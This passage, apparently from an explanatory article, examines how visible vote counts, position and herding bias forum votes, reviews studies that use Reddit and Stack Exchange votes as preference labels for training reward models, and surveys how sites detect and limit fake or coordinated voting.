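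Some of the effect came from changes in how workers judged the stories. Among workers who clicked through to a story's full text, 66% of those who could see vote counts recommended it, compared with 50% of those who couldn't. Hogg and Lerman also found a rise when they compared the same story with and without counts, so the increase did not come only from workers opening better stories.

Workers who saw counts also made less effort. They spent about 40 seconds, or 20%, less on the task, and those who opened any stories opened an average of 2.5 instead of 4.3. The final votes still matched the stories' appeal about as well as they did without counts. With the most recently recommended story at the top, the correlation was 0.77 without counts and 0.79 with them. With the stories in a fixed order, it fell from 0.45 to 0.34 when counts were shown. That drop was not statistically significant,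 but an experiment with two worlds per arrangement could easily miss a moderate loss of quality.

Burghardt and colleagues found that invented scores made no significant difference after allowing for position, which suggests that the number itself has even less influence. But they always put the answer with the higher score higher on the page, as Stack Exchange does. Their result means that workers paid no attention to whether the score at a given position was large or small. It can't rule out that workers trusted the top answer because they saw it had the most votes. They acknowledge this, and report that early results from experiments in which scores were unrelated to position also showed a minimal effect.

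The tasks may explain some of the difference between these studies. Burghardt's workers had to pick the most correct answer to a question about English, which they could judge for themselves. Music Lab participants were choosing among unfamiliar songs, and the download counts gave them a reason to try one song before another. The experiments show that a visible count can sway people even when it doesn't change an item's position, but that the effect is much larger when the site also sorts by that count.

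### Hiding the score

The obvious remedy is to hide the score, at least while it is based on only a few votes. Since 2013, Reddit has let subreddit moderators hide comment scores for a fixed period. Tausczik and Cupani, in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, describe this as partially disabling the site's filtering by votes. The option disables very little of that filtering, however. According to the how-to site ITGeared, moderators can hide scores for up to 24 hours, but the software still uses them to sort comments.

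When scores are hidden, readers of a sorted page can still see which comment is winning, and they look at it first. If position influences voters more than the score does, as Hogg and Lerman's estimates imply, hiding the score leaves the larger influence in place. Contest mode, which r/AmItheAsshole tried, removes both influences.

Glenski and Weninger randomly delayed their fake votes, which gives some idea of how long to hide scores. A fake upvote still affected comments when it came half an hour after they were posted, but had no detectable effect after an hour. The results for downvotes were less regular. For posts, both kinds of vote still had an effect after an hour. Hiding comment scores for the first hour or so should cover the time when one upvote sways people most. However, late votes on comments may also matter less because fewer people are still reading.

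Some sites hide scores permanently, as Hacker News does with the scores of other people's comments. In 2014, Reddit stopped displaying separate totals of upvotes and downvotes but continued to show the points. The Daily Dot collected users' objections. One user, who moderated a subreddit with about 100,000 subscribers, had used the separate totals to spot spam. Another said the totals were important in small communities for seeing how readers had received an opinion.

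In Hogg and Lerman's control groups, people who saw no vote counts took longer and opened more stories. Their votes were more evenly spread but no better at identifying the appealing stories. Hiding scores is therefore a poor choice for a site that wants visitors to find something good quickly. A developer who pays people to judge answers has more reason to hide them, because the developer is paying for that extra effort.

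### What labellers share

Labellers usually can't see one another's choices, so they have nobody to copy. A thumbs-down in a chat product is also private. Copying is possible only in special cases, such as when a reviewer checks a label while seeing the first person's choice. That reviewer is in much the same position as the second voter in Muchnik's experiment.

But people can make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers. Labellers on a project read the same instructions and practise on the same examples, and the same reviewers correct them. In the buying process Lambert describes, developers discard much of the first batches, which gives everyone still working on the contract a common idea of what the developer wants. If ρ is the correlation between any two labellers' errors on the same pair, averaging n labels removes only as much error as averaging a smaller number of independent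 ones:

effective number of labels = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, five labels are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.05, a hundred labels are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and no number of labels is equivalent to more than 20. The same formula applies to forum votes, whatever causes the correlation.

Shared influences can do more harm in training than copying does on a forum. In Music Lab, chance helped different songs in different worlds, and errors that random would largely cancel out across thousands of prompts. But an instruction that makes labellers favour long answers skews their judgments the same way on every prompt, so those errors don't cancel out.

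Developers want some of this influence. They write instructions to replace each labeller's private taste with a common standard, for example about when an answer is unsafe. But the design of a screen or question can also shift choices in ways nobody intended, and the labels alone don't show when this has happened.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to shift people's choices. Their participants compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. People can judge such routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned so far, called partial return, or consider regret, which is how many points the route's decisions have lost compared with the best possible play.

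Suppose the goal is four moves away. Route A spends three moves going away from it but collects two coins, and scores −1. Route B spends three moves going towards it and scores −3. Partial return favours A by 2 points, so the logistic function gives A an 88% chance of winning the comparison. Regret also counts the moves still needed to reach the goal, which are seven for A and one for B. It therefore favours B by 4 points and gives B a 98% chance. If a training method assumes that people follow one rule when they actually follow the other, it will produce a wrong interpretation of their choices.

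In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each route's partial return or its regret on the screen. They did not tell participants to use the figure, but choices moved significantly towards the rule it came from. In another, they taught each group of ten participants one of the rules, and choices again moved towards the rule taught. When people learned a rule in one game and then applied it in another, only partial return had a lasting effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Changing only the question, originally "Which path do you prefer?", also shifted choices, but only for some rules in some settings.

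These were games with known rewards, and comparing two chatbot answers usually involves no sequence of moves, so the particular rules don't carry over. But what the screen shows probably influences people in both settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this influence as an opportunity, because reward functions learned from the groups shown the figures led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group. Training people didn't always help. Reward functions learned from participants trained in partial return performed comparatively poorly, even though those participants followed the rule more closely.

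### When labellers consult the same model

A language model is a particularly strong shared influence because thousands of labellers can ask the same one. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how seeing a model's suggestions first affects people's decisions. They recruited 410 people to mark which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, mainly in New York about COVID-19 vaccination. Five people read each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

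Without suggestions, at least three of the five people chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them, and it stayed in that range when the screen said that they came from an AI. All five people chose 8% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 38% when the software had already highlighted them.

A developer who used agreement as a measure of quality would think the assisted labels were much better. The assisted participants also felt more confident, although they worked no faster and did no better on comprehension questions. Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4 itself. Its average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. The suggestions also changed what someone might conclude about the community from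 the data. Unaided readers found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while readers with suggestions found 19.

Choosing themes from a long list is harder than choosing between two answers, and people may lean on suggestions less when the task is easier. The participants also saw the suggestions without asking for them, although many crowdworkers do ask a language model for help. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed a language model wrote. Nine respondents admitted to using generative AI on parts of the survey.

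The signs that crowdworkers had used AI were mostly in their writing. Among the 44 researchers, 64% mentioned an AI-like style, 32% noticed very similar answers from different workers, and 32% saw leftover formatting marks. A preference label is just a click, so a labeller who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict leaves little trace. Unusual speed, which 64% of the researchers also mentioned, would be one of the few signs left, but careless labellers are also fast.

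The survey doesn't show how often this happens in preference labelling. When it does happen, the reward model learns some of the chatbot's preferences, including any bias towards longer answers or one position on the screen, from data the developer bought as human judgement. Warnings were the most common precaution among researchers who had expected the problem, but Velutharambath and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell whether warnings work.

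A comparison group like Schroeder's unaided one would be a better check, at least for influences the developer controls. A developer can have a separate group label a sample of the same pairs without the suggestions, or with a differently worded question. If the two groups' choices differ by more than chance allows, the screen or the instructions are affecting the labels, even if people within each group agree closely.

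## Forum votes used directly as training labels

Developers who turn forum votes into preference labels bring the effects of exposure, position and herding into the reward model's training data. The votes are still attractive because forums hold millions of answers that readers have already judged, and copying the votes costs far less than a labelling contract.

### From vote counts to pairs

Anthropic's researchers tried this in 2021. They added a stage of training on forum data between a model's ordinary training on text and its training on a small set of preference labels. For Stack Exchange, they gave each answer a score:

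score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked accepted the answer

Answers with negative votes scored −1. The researchers then paired differently scored answers to the same question and labelled the higher-scoring one as better, producing 5.8 million training pairs. Rounding the scores removed small differences, so answers with 5 to 10 upvotes all scored 3 unless accepted. They made another 1.1 million pairs from Reddit, where the comment with more upvotes counted as better. Neither rule adjusted for posting time.

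The extra stage of training on forum votes helped models with more than about a billion parameters, especially when only 500 preference pairs were available for the final stage. Training on the forum's exact ranking worked less well than splitting each pair into two separate judgements, that one answer was good and the other bad. Splitting the pairs raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points with 500 preference pairs and 2 points with 5,000. The researchers suspected that a model trained on the ranking had to unlearn parts of it later. Training only on the votes, without also teaching the model to imitate the better answers, often did worse than skipping the stage. They guessed that such a model learns trivial features, such as length.

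Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, kept more of the information in the vote counts. They took 905,000 Stack Exchange questions, each with at least one pair of answers in which the leader had 30% more upvotes. For each pair, the loss was

loss = max(0, m − (r(more upvotes) − r(fewer upvotes)))

where m is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two upvote counts. With 100 upvotes against 10, training pushes the rewards apart until they differ by 1. With 13 against 10, it stops at 0.11. This prevents the infinite differences that the Bradley-Terry loss allows, but it also demands the largest differences in reward where the vote gap is widest, and exposure can widen a gap as easily as quality can. Rosset and colleagues acknowledged that position and early popularity affect upvotes.

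A small model trained on upvotes alone was bad at judging answers written by language models. People compared such answers for 500 difficult questions, and the model agreed with the majority only 38.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It also gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly.

The remedy was to add pairs that each illustrated a chosen principle. Some ranked an answer on the topic above an answer to a different question. Others ranked an answer written with relevant sources above one written without them, or marked an answer as worse because a language model had inserted false claims into it. With all the principles included, agreement rose to 66.8%.

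Adding off-topic answers written by people left agreement at 34.2%. It passed 50% only when Rosset and colleagues added pairs of answers written by a language model. The first model's main problem was therefore probably that it had not been trained on machine-written text, which better votes on human answers would not have fixed.

### Stanford's time filter

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, last updated in March 2023, has 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits where people ask for help or explanations. In an attempt to correct for exposure, it includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also written later.

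Suppose 1,000 people see an early comment and 400 see a later one. If 5% of viewers upvote the early comment, it gets 50 upvotes, and the later one needs upvotes from more than 12.5% of its viewers to beat it. When the later comment wins anyway, its viewers probably liked it more. When the early comment wins, it may have been better or may just have had a larger audience, so the pair is left out. (One of the selection rules in the dataset's description has the order backwards, but the rest of the description is clear.)

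Kawin Ethayarajh, one of the dataset's creators, explained how they arrived at the filter in an online thread, *Any Discussion in the original paper*. They had first treated the higher-scoring comment in every pair as the better one, but neither of the two language models they tried could learn anything useful about those labels from the text. In the pairs that were easiest to learn, the later comment always had the higher score. After filtering, the labels were about as learnable as those in Anthropic's data on helpful answers. In the unfiltered data, the effect of posting time on scores had apparently obscured readers' opinions of the comments.

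The filter discards every pair in which the early comment was better. It also relies on later comments having smaller audiences, which Reddit's sorting can reverse. If a late comment gets a few quick upvotes and jumps to the top, 2,000 people might see it, and it would then need upvotes from just over 2.5% of them to beat the early comment's 50.

Herding also remains a problem. The dataset's creators acknowledge that their labels may differ from what people would choose if they voted independently, since a visible high score attracts more upvotes. They thank Stoddard for pointing this out, and warn that models trained on the data may not generalise to settings where people vote without seeing scores, which include ordinary preference labelling.

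The filter also creates a new shortcut, because the later comment wins every pair. Any sign that a comment was posted late, such as a mention of what others have already said, helps predict the label, even if it doesn't make the comment better.

Busy discussions could also dominate the data. The creators took at most 50 comments from each post, but 50 comments can still form up to 1,225 pairs. They advise developers to limit the number of pairs per post and to favour pairs in which one score is at least double the other. In their example from a cooking subreddit, training on at most five such pairs per post improved accuracy on test pairs with closer scores.

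A language model fine-tuned on the whole dataset predicts the winner of a pair 72% to 73% of the time, with accuracy ranging from 65% to 80% across subreddits. Because the test pairs passed through the same filter as the training pairs, these figures measure how well the model predicts Reddit scores. Testing whether those scores match people's preferences requires a separate experiment.

### Reddit scores against independent choices

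*GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) was an experiment run as an online game. Players saw two pictures posted to the same subreddit, with titles but no scores, and picked the one they preferred. They also guessed which had scored higher on Reddit, which made the game fun. In about a week, 2,660 players made 20,674 choices, or roughly 50 for each of 400 pairs.

Most players preferred the picture with the higher Reddit score in 68% of pairs. This rose to nearly 90% when one picture came from the top 5% of its subreddit and the other from the bottom half. Glenski and colleagues concluded that differences within the top quarter of scores were not meaningful. Individual players preferred the higher-scoring picture only 54% of the time, so a Reddit score poorly predicts what any one person would choose.

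Some of the mismatches come from near-even splits, where the majority among 50 players is partly luck and no score could predict it reliably. But even where players agreed most, Reddit's scores matched the majority only about 75% of the time, so near-even splits can't explain all the mismatches. Scores were more accurate in smaller subreddits, where fewer posts compete for attention, although eight subreddits are too few to establish a pattern.

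The 90% figure is based on few pairs, because most of the pictures in the game had fairly similar scores. Many players also came from a subreddit about games and might not share the tastes of people who follow photography. Players took less than half a minute per pair on average, while comparing two answers about tax law might take several minutes. The percentages may therefore not apply to the question-and-answer subreddits in the Stanford data.

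### Fifteen million pairs from Stack Exchange

*WorldPM*, by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, is the largest published test of training on votes. It first compared three forums, using 800,000 pairs of replies from each. The two replies in a pair had different net votes, and the one with more was labelled as better. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on pairs from elsewhere, where guessing would score 50%.

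| Source of votes | Choices by Chatbot Arena visitors | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench, a general test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Stack Exchange did best on every test. Its strict moderation probably helps, and most of its questions have fewer than six answers, so a new answer is less likely to get lost. The Reddit model also learned something from pairs with no time filter, although the Stanford group had found nothing learnable in theirs. The two groups used different models, subreddits and measures, so the results don't directly conflict, but they show that unfiltered Reddit votes can sometimes be useful.

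Surprisingly, a model trained only on votes on mathematical answers predicted chatbot users' choices as well as one trained on the whole site. Voters on a mathematics forum and chatbot users evidently reward some of the same things.

Wang and colleagues then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, counting the questioner's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once. The results followed three patterns as the training data grew.

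On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or is well written but off the point, all three models improved steadily. The loss followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion each time the data doubled. Votes alone can therefore teach a reward model to spot irrelevant answers, whereas Rosset's much smaller model needed special pairs to learn this.

On objective tests, where one answer is correct and the other is not, improvement depended on model size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model got slightly better at following instructions and on one programming test, but worse at harder programming and science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six tests.

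More data did not help on subjective tests, where the labels record the preferences of Arena visitors, trained labellers or GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or rose. Wang and colleagues traced part of this to answer length. Longer answers get slightly more votes on Stack Exchange, and early in training the model relied on length more than the votes justified. It picked the higher-voted answer 82% of the time when that answer was the longer one, but only 57% when it was the shorter one.

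As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The model had learned the most common pattern first and then, gradually, the exceptions. Larger models also relied less on length, which lowered their scores on tests whose judges liked long answers. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but neither improved with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the people or models judging the tests also disagree about things other than style.

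Two tests support the explanation based on length. In both, the reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 256 for each question, and a language model judged that answer. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until the reward model had trained on about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instruction, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after only 600,000 pairs.

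The decline in reliance on length is encouraging, but more pairs can correct that reliance only where it exceeds the voters' own preference for length, because the model is learning to predict their votes.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using forum votes only for a first stage of training, as Anthropic did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three sets of ordinary preference labels, with and without the forum stage. On one programming test, the forum stage helped less as the number of ordinary labeled pairs grew. It raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% with about 7,000 pairs, from 67.3% to 70.2% with 100,000, and from 72.2% to 73.5% with 800,000. Results on safety tests were mixed.

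### Why narrow leads train as well as wide ones

A lead of one or two votes seems weak evidence that an answer is better. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped their pairs of answers by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group.

| Difference in votes | Arena visitors' choices | Correct against incorrect | RewardBench | RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1% | 59.4% | 79.9% | 75.2% |
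| 3–5 | 62.6% | 59.5% | 84.2% | 73.6% |
| 6–10 | 62.3% | 59.3% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 11 or more | 62.5% | 60.5% | 85.2% | 71.1% |

They concluded that the size of the vote lead hardly matters, and the first two columns support this. Models trained on the narrowest leads scored about 5 points lower on RewardBench than those trained on the widest, but 4 points higher on RM-Bench.

That is odd if chance is the only source of error in the labels. Suppose equally many people see two answers, votes arrive independently, and one answer attracts upvotes twice as fast as the other. When the two differ by one vote, the better answer is ahead two times in three. When they differ by two votes, it is ahead four times in five, and when they differ by eleven, almost always. Under the rule that a label with error rate e is worth (1 − 2e)² of a clean one, a label based on a one-vote lead is worth about a ninth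 of a clean one.

One explanation is that each group contained enough pairs for random errors to average out, as they do with ordinary labels. Another is that wide gaps may partly reflect how many people saw each answer. If 3% of viewers upvote each of two equally good answers, and 1,000 people see one while 200 see the other, the answers get 30 and 6 upvotes, a 24-vote gap caused entirely by exposure. Narrow gaps could be more affected by chance and wide gaps by exposure, and the two effects could roughly cancel in the test results.

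The table can't separate these explanations, and Wang and colleagues describe no correction for posting time. Exposure probably does matter on Stack Exchange, since Burghardt and colleagues found that older answers listed first had an advantage. A fairly direct check would be to train one model on Stack Exchange pairs that pass the Stanford filter and another on an equal number of unfiltered pairs. If the first model did much better, exposure would be the likely reason.

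Exposure, unlike chance, may also bias many labels in the same direction. For example, if the first answers on a forum tend to be brief, they would have more time to collect votes, and a reward model trained on those votes would learn to favour brevity.

Wang and colleagues at first expected the labels to be noisy, so they discarded pairs in which an existing reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes. This raised the Quora model's RewardBench score from 69.0% to 85.4%, but the Stack Exchange model's only from 84.4% to 84.9%. They then trained a model only on the discarded Stack Exchange pairs that the existing reward model had contradicted most strongly. It scored 15.8%, so reversing its choices would have given 84.2%.

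The paper concludes from this result that the filter imposes the existing reward model's taste, and that developers should treat the labels that contradict that model as genuine human preferences. But wrong labels would have the same effect, because a model trained on reversed labels picks the worse answer. On questions with correct answers, the model trained on the discarded pairs preferred the correct one only 35% of the time. Taste doesn't convincingly explain that, so at least some of the discarded labels were probably misleading.

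### When the better answer depends on the subreddit

Pooling votes from many communities assumes that they like the same things. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with 1.37 million pairs from 187 subreddits about finance, science, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. It used the Stanford time filter, required the winner's score to be at least double the loser's, and took at most five pairs from each discussion.

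Reward models trained with the subreddit's name in front of the question were only 0.1 percentage points more accurate in science than models trained without it (66.2% versus 66.1%), and 1.2 points more accurate in gender and sexuality (64.5% versus 63.3%). Most of what the models learned about votes was therefore either common to the subreddits in each group or already clear from the question.

The subreddit's name made more difference to the answers a model wrote. Kumar and colleagues used DPO to train one language model with subreddit names and another without them. They then asked people, many of whom used the subreddit in question, which model's answer would get more upvotes there. The judges chose the model trained with names 46.5% of the time and the one trained without them 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. In r/Conservative the gap was much wider, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Giving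 the model the name of a random subreddit from the same group made its answers worse, according to GPT-4, so the model had learned something about particular communities.

The method still treats each subreddit as having a single taste. Reddit publishes only vote totals, so Kumar and colleagues couldn't see disagreements among a subreddit's members. They also warn that answers tailored to a community may reinforce its stereotypes and leave out members with minority views.

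Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small benefit from modeling communities separately in *VASTU*. They collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and trained models to distinguish comments in the top 5% of a subreddit's scores from those in the bottom 70%. When shown one comment from each group, the best model trained on all the subreddits together rated the high-scoring one higher 73% of the time. Training a separate model for each subreddit raised this to 74%. A simpler statistical model improved more, from 65% to 69%.

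General-purpose chatbots without such training did worse. The best, GPT-4o, reached 62% even when it could see the subreddit's description and the comment being answered. With simple instructions, the chatbots missed over 80% of the comments that communities had voted into the top 5%, including inside jokes and personal stories. Goyal and colleagues see this as a failure to recognise local values. However, some of the errors may come from the labels, since a comment's final score also depends on when it appeared and how many people saw it, which can't be determined from its text.

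### Training a policy on Reddit's approval

A reward model that predicts votes well may still be a poor guide for training. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained one on about 360,000 Reddit comments to judge whether a reply suited its conversation. They counted a reply as successful if its score was at least 40% of that of the comment it answered, so a reply with 40 points succeeds under a comment with 100 but fails under one with 1,000. The relative threshold partly adjusts for audience size, but not for the order in which replies arrived.

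Scott and Roberts built one version of their score predictor that saw only the conversation and another that also saw details such as the subreddit and the time of posting. The second predicted scores better, but language models trained with it turned out worse. Scott and Roberts had expected such details to provide shortcuts. For instance, knowing that a comment appeared at a busy hour helps predict its score but doesn't help a model write a better one. Kumar and colleagues found the subreddit's name useful because they were writing for that subreddit, whereas an ordinary chat has no subreddit.

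Scott and Roberts used the conversation-only version to train six language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. The models' accuracy at recognising humour rose by at most 2.9 percentage points, and they became less truthful on a test of common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell even when the language model was trained on ordinary chat prompts and never saw a Reddit comment, so the decline must have come through the reward. The Stanford team that built the dataset had warned that the comment Reddit users prefer is not necessarily more factual, and that most comments cite no sources.

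## How sites defend against coordinated and fake votes

Anyone who trains a model on forum votes also trains it on the fake votes the forum failed to remove. People have cheated for as long as votes have decided what readers see, because ranking near the top of a popular site brings attention, which is worth money or influence. Cheating takes three main forms: one person votes through many accounts, real people agree to vote together (brigading), or somebody buys votes.

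### Many accounts, organised groups and bought votes

In July 2014, Reddit banned Unidan, a biologist who answered questions about animals and was one of the site's best-known users. Staff said Unidan had used other accounts to upvote Unidan's own posts and to downvote posts competing for attention and opponents in arguments. Unidan admitted to having five such accounts.

Digg, a news site where readers could "digg" a story to promote it or "bury" it, had trouble with organised groups. In August 2010 the left-leaning news site AlterNet published an investigation of the Digg Patriots, a mailing list on which nearly a hundred conservative users told one another which stories to bury. The investigator estimated that the group could bury more than 90% of the submissions from certain users and websites within three hours. The group's messages were evidence of coordination, but outsiders couldn't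 check the 90% estimate because Digg kept its bury records private.

The journalist Annalee Newitz bought votes on Digg in 2007 for an article in *Wired*. Newitz set up a deliberately pointless blog of crowd photographs and paid a service to promote it. The blog reached Digg's front page and finished with 124 votes, more than half of them from people who had not been paid. Even if Digg had later removed the bought votes, the blog would have kept over 60 votes that it probably would never have received without the bought ones.

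These cases leave different evidence. One person's accounts may share a device or an internet connection. Members of a mailing list have their own devices and perhaps years of normal activity, so only the pattern of their votes connects them. A vote seller may control fake accounts or pay real people, and a site that catches one kind of seller can miss the other.

### How few votes it takes

A few votes can matter because most readers don't vote. Glenski and colleagues estimated that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view. At that rate, a post seen by 4,000 people gets 10 votes, and votes from five extra accounts would raise the total to 15.

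In an experiment that cast random votes on Reddit posts, a single fake upvote made a post 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points. The effect of an upvote was statistically significant in 22% of the 500 largest subreddits examined, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. Subreddits with more submissions were no less likely to show the effect, so a busy community isn't necessarily better protected. The researchers warned that several fake votes would probably have a larger effect than one.

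Reddit's formulas also give early votes more weight. Nine extra upvotes raise a new post's "hot" score as much as 9,000 extra upvotes raise the score of a post that already has 1,000 net votes. Under the "best" sort for comments, five extra upvotes lift a new comment's score from 0.38 to 0.79, just above the score of a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote.

### Limiting and weighting votes

The simplest defence is to restrict who can vote. Stack Exchange users need 15 points of reputation to vote up and 125 to vote down, and they earn most of it when other people upvote their posts. On Hacker News, only users with enough karma, the site's version of reputation, can downvote comments. This defence works only if earning the right to vote takes too much effort for one person to repeat across many accounts.

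Reputation requirements don't stop established users from joining a brigade, and they exclude honest newcomers from voting on sites that already have too few votes. An account also keeps its history and reputation when somebody sells it. One Reddit moderator has proposed a minimum account age, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. That would delay every new reader as well as new bots.

A site can instead let everybody vote and give some votes more weight. Suppose voters are choosing the better of two items and make their mistakes independently. If a voter is right with probability p, the best weight for that vote is

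weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right half the time gets 0. If the site assumes that an account without a history is right half the time, a hundred new accounts add nothing to the total.

Sites rarely know which users are right, so they usually rely on reputation instead, which measures how much other people liked a user's own posts. LessWrong, for example, lets users cast a "strong" vote, worth 1 point from a new user and 6 from somebody with 1,000 karma. Friends who upvote one another's posts therefore gain heavier votes as well as higher scores, even if they don't intend to cheat. The formula also treats votes as independent, so it gives far too much weight to ten reputable users who vote together.

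Public reputation also attracts cheating, because a ranking of users gives them a reason to collect votes and shows advertisers which users are worth paying. Willison (2007) noted that Digg was dropping its list of top users, and remarked on how much such a simple feature could affect people's behaviour.

Slashdot, a technology news site that began in 1997, rations votes. Software chooses moderators at random from regular readers with a good record and gives each five points to use within three days. A point moves a comment up or down one step on a scale from −1 to 5. Moderators can't vote in discussions where they have commented.

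Random selection is a strong defence against brigades. Suppose that 50,000 users are eligible, 500 have points on a given day, and a group of 100 wants to bury a comment. On average, only one member of the group has points that day, so the group has five votes, compared with 100 on a site where anyone can vote at any time. But random selection also keeps 99% of honest readers from voting that day. Capping comment scores at 5 limits what a group can gain, but it also hides the difference between a good comment and an exceptional one.

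In 1999 Slashdot began asking other users to review the moderators. In the original system, a reviewer looked at about ten past decisions and marked each one fair or unfair. Moderators who collected many unfair marks became less likely to receive moderation points again, but the comments they had moderated kept their scores. This method works only if most reviewers are honest and willing to do the extra work.

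Cliff Lampe and Paul Resnick studied Slashdot's records in 2004 and found that users generally agreed the moderation was fair. But when reviewers judged a decision unfair, another moderator had offset it only about half the time. Much of a discussion could also be over before moderators identified its best and worst comments. Slashdot's review was therefore better for choosing moderators than for correcting scores.

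### Hiding whether a vote counted

Reddit uses secret software to identify and cancel votes cast by bots. If a bot's owner could see that its votes no longer counted, they could look for what had exposed the bot and change it. Mills describes how Reddit made this harder by "fuzzing", or displaying false totals of upvotes and downvotes. The difference between the two totals was supposed to remain accurate.

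If a post really had 1,000 upvotes and 200 downvotes, Reddit could display 1,300 and 500. The net would still be 800, but the apparent approval would fall from 83% to 72%, and readers could not tell how much of the disapproval was real. In a case that Mills cites, someone asked why a report of North and South Korea exchanging artillery fire had almost 5,000 downvotes in a world news subreddit. A Reddit employee explained that the site fuzzed its vote totals.

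Fuzzing protects a site's method of detecting fake votes, so it is useful only if the site can already detect some of them. It protects less when the site shows the exact difference between upvotes and downvotes, because a voter on a post with no other voters can tell that a vote didn't count if the score doesn't change. When Reddit stopped showing the upvote and downvote totals in 2014, it replaced them with what Glenski and colleagues call "a semi-accurate points system".

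Discarding votes silently makes cheating more expensive. If a site discards a share d of bought votes, a buyer pays

price per counted vote = list price / (1 − d)

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives one seller's list price as 2 cents an upvote. It calculates that 20 votes, costing 40 cents, would lift a planted post into the score range of posts that chatbots quote. If Reddit discarded 90% of the votes, the same lift would cost $4. This estimate is rough because a list price doesn't show what the seller delivers, but even a very good filter may leave fake votes affordable for a company promoting a product.

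Reddit can also hide everything an account posts without telling its owner, which users call a shadowban. Volunteer moderators learn little about how the site's filters work, because their screens usually show only that "Auto" removed something. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes how, about five years earlier, a third-party app accidentally displayed the filter's notes. They included the account's age, karma and number of reports, its internet and email providers, and technical details of its browser and connection.

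None of these signals proves that an account is fake. An honest newcomer on a shared connection may resemble a spammer on several of them. If the site silently stops counting the newcomer's votes instead of openly banning them, they may never notice that they have a reason to appeal.

### Finding accounts that vote together

Software can compare voting records to find brigades and sets of fake accounts. If two people each vote on 100 posts chosen at random from 10,000, they should have about one post in common, because 100 × 100 / 10,000 = 1. Twenty posts in common would be very suspicious.

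But people don't choose posts at random. If both users read only one subreddit, with 400 posts, they should have 25 in common, so 20 would be unremarkable. To judge how unusual an overlap is, a site has to estimate which posts each user saw. Agreement about obscure posts is stronger evidence of coordination than agreement about front-page posts, and so is repeatedly voting within minutes of each other.

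In 2006, Digg changed its formula to account for the diversity of a story's voters. Votes from users who regularly supported one another counted for less than votes from people who seldom voted for the same things. This limits a clique's influence without the site having to prove that the clique cheated. Bridging also uses past agreement between voters, though mainly to deal with sincere disagreement.

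Defences against coordinated voting penalise honest groups too. Colleagues who see a link to their company's product in a group chat may all sincerely like it and upvote it within a few minutes. Hacker News tells users not to ask for upvotes, whether or not the voters would be sincere.

Even a very accurate detector can flag more honest voters than cheats when cheats are rare. Suppose a site has 10 million voters and 10,000 of them are cheating. A detector that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest voters will flag 9,000 cheats and 9,990 honest people. The site could require more evidence before acting, but it would then catch fewer cheats. Cancelling a suspicious vote is therefore safer than banning the voter, because an honest person loses much less.

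Stack Exchange looks for a simpler pattern: one user voting on another user's posts many times in a short period. A script checks for this daily and reverses the votes, along with the reputation they gave or took away. The author sees the correction in their reputation history. Stack Exchange doesn't publish the thresholds the script uses. The script also covers downvotes, which protects people from an angry user who votes down all their old answers.

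The script is based on the assumption that honest voters respond to individual posts, while cheaters respond to the person who wrote them. An honest reader who discovers a helpful author and upvotes ten of their old answers therefore has those votes removed. The script is also poorly suited to detecting a brigade in which each member votes only once, because no single voter stands out.

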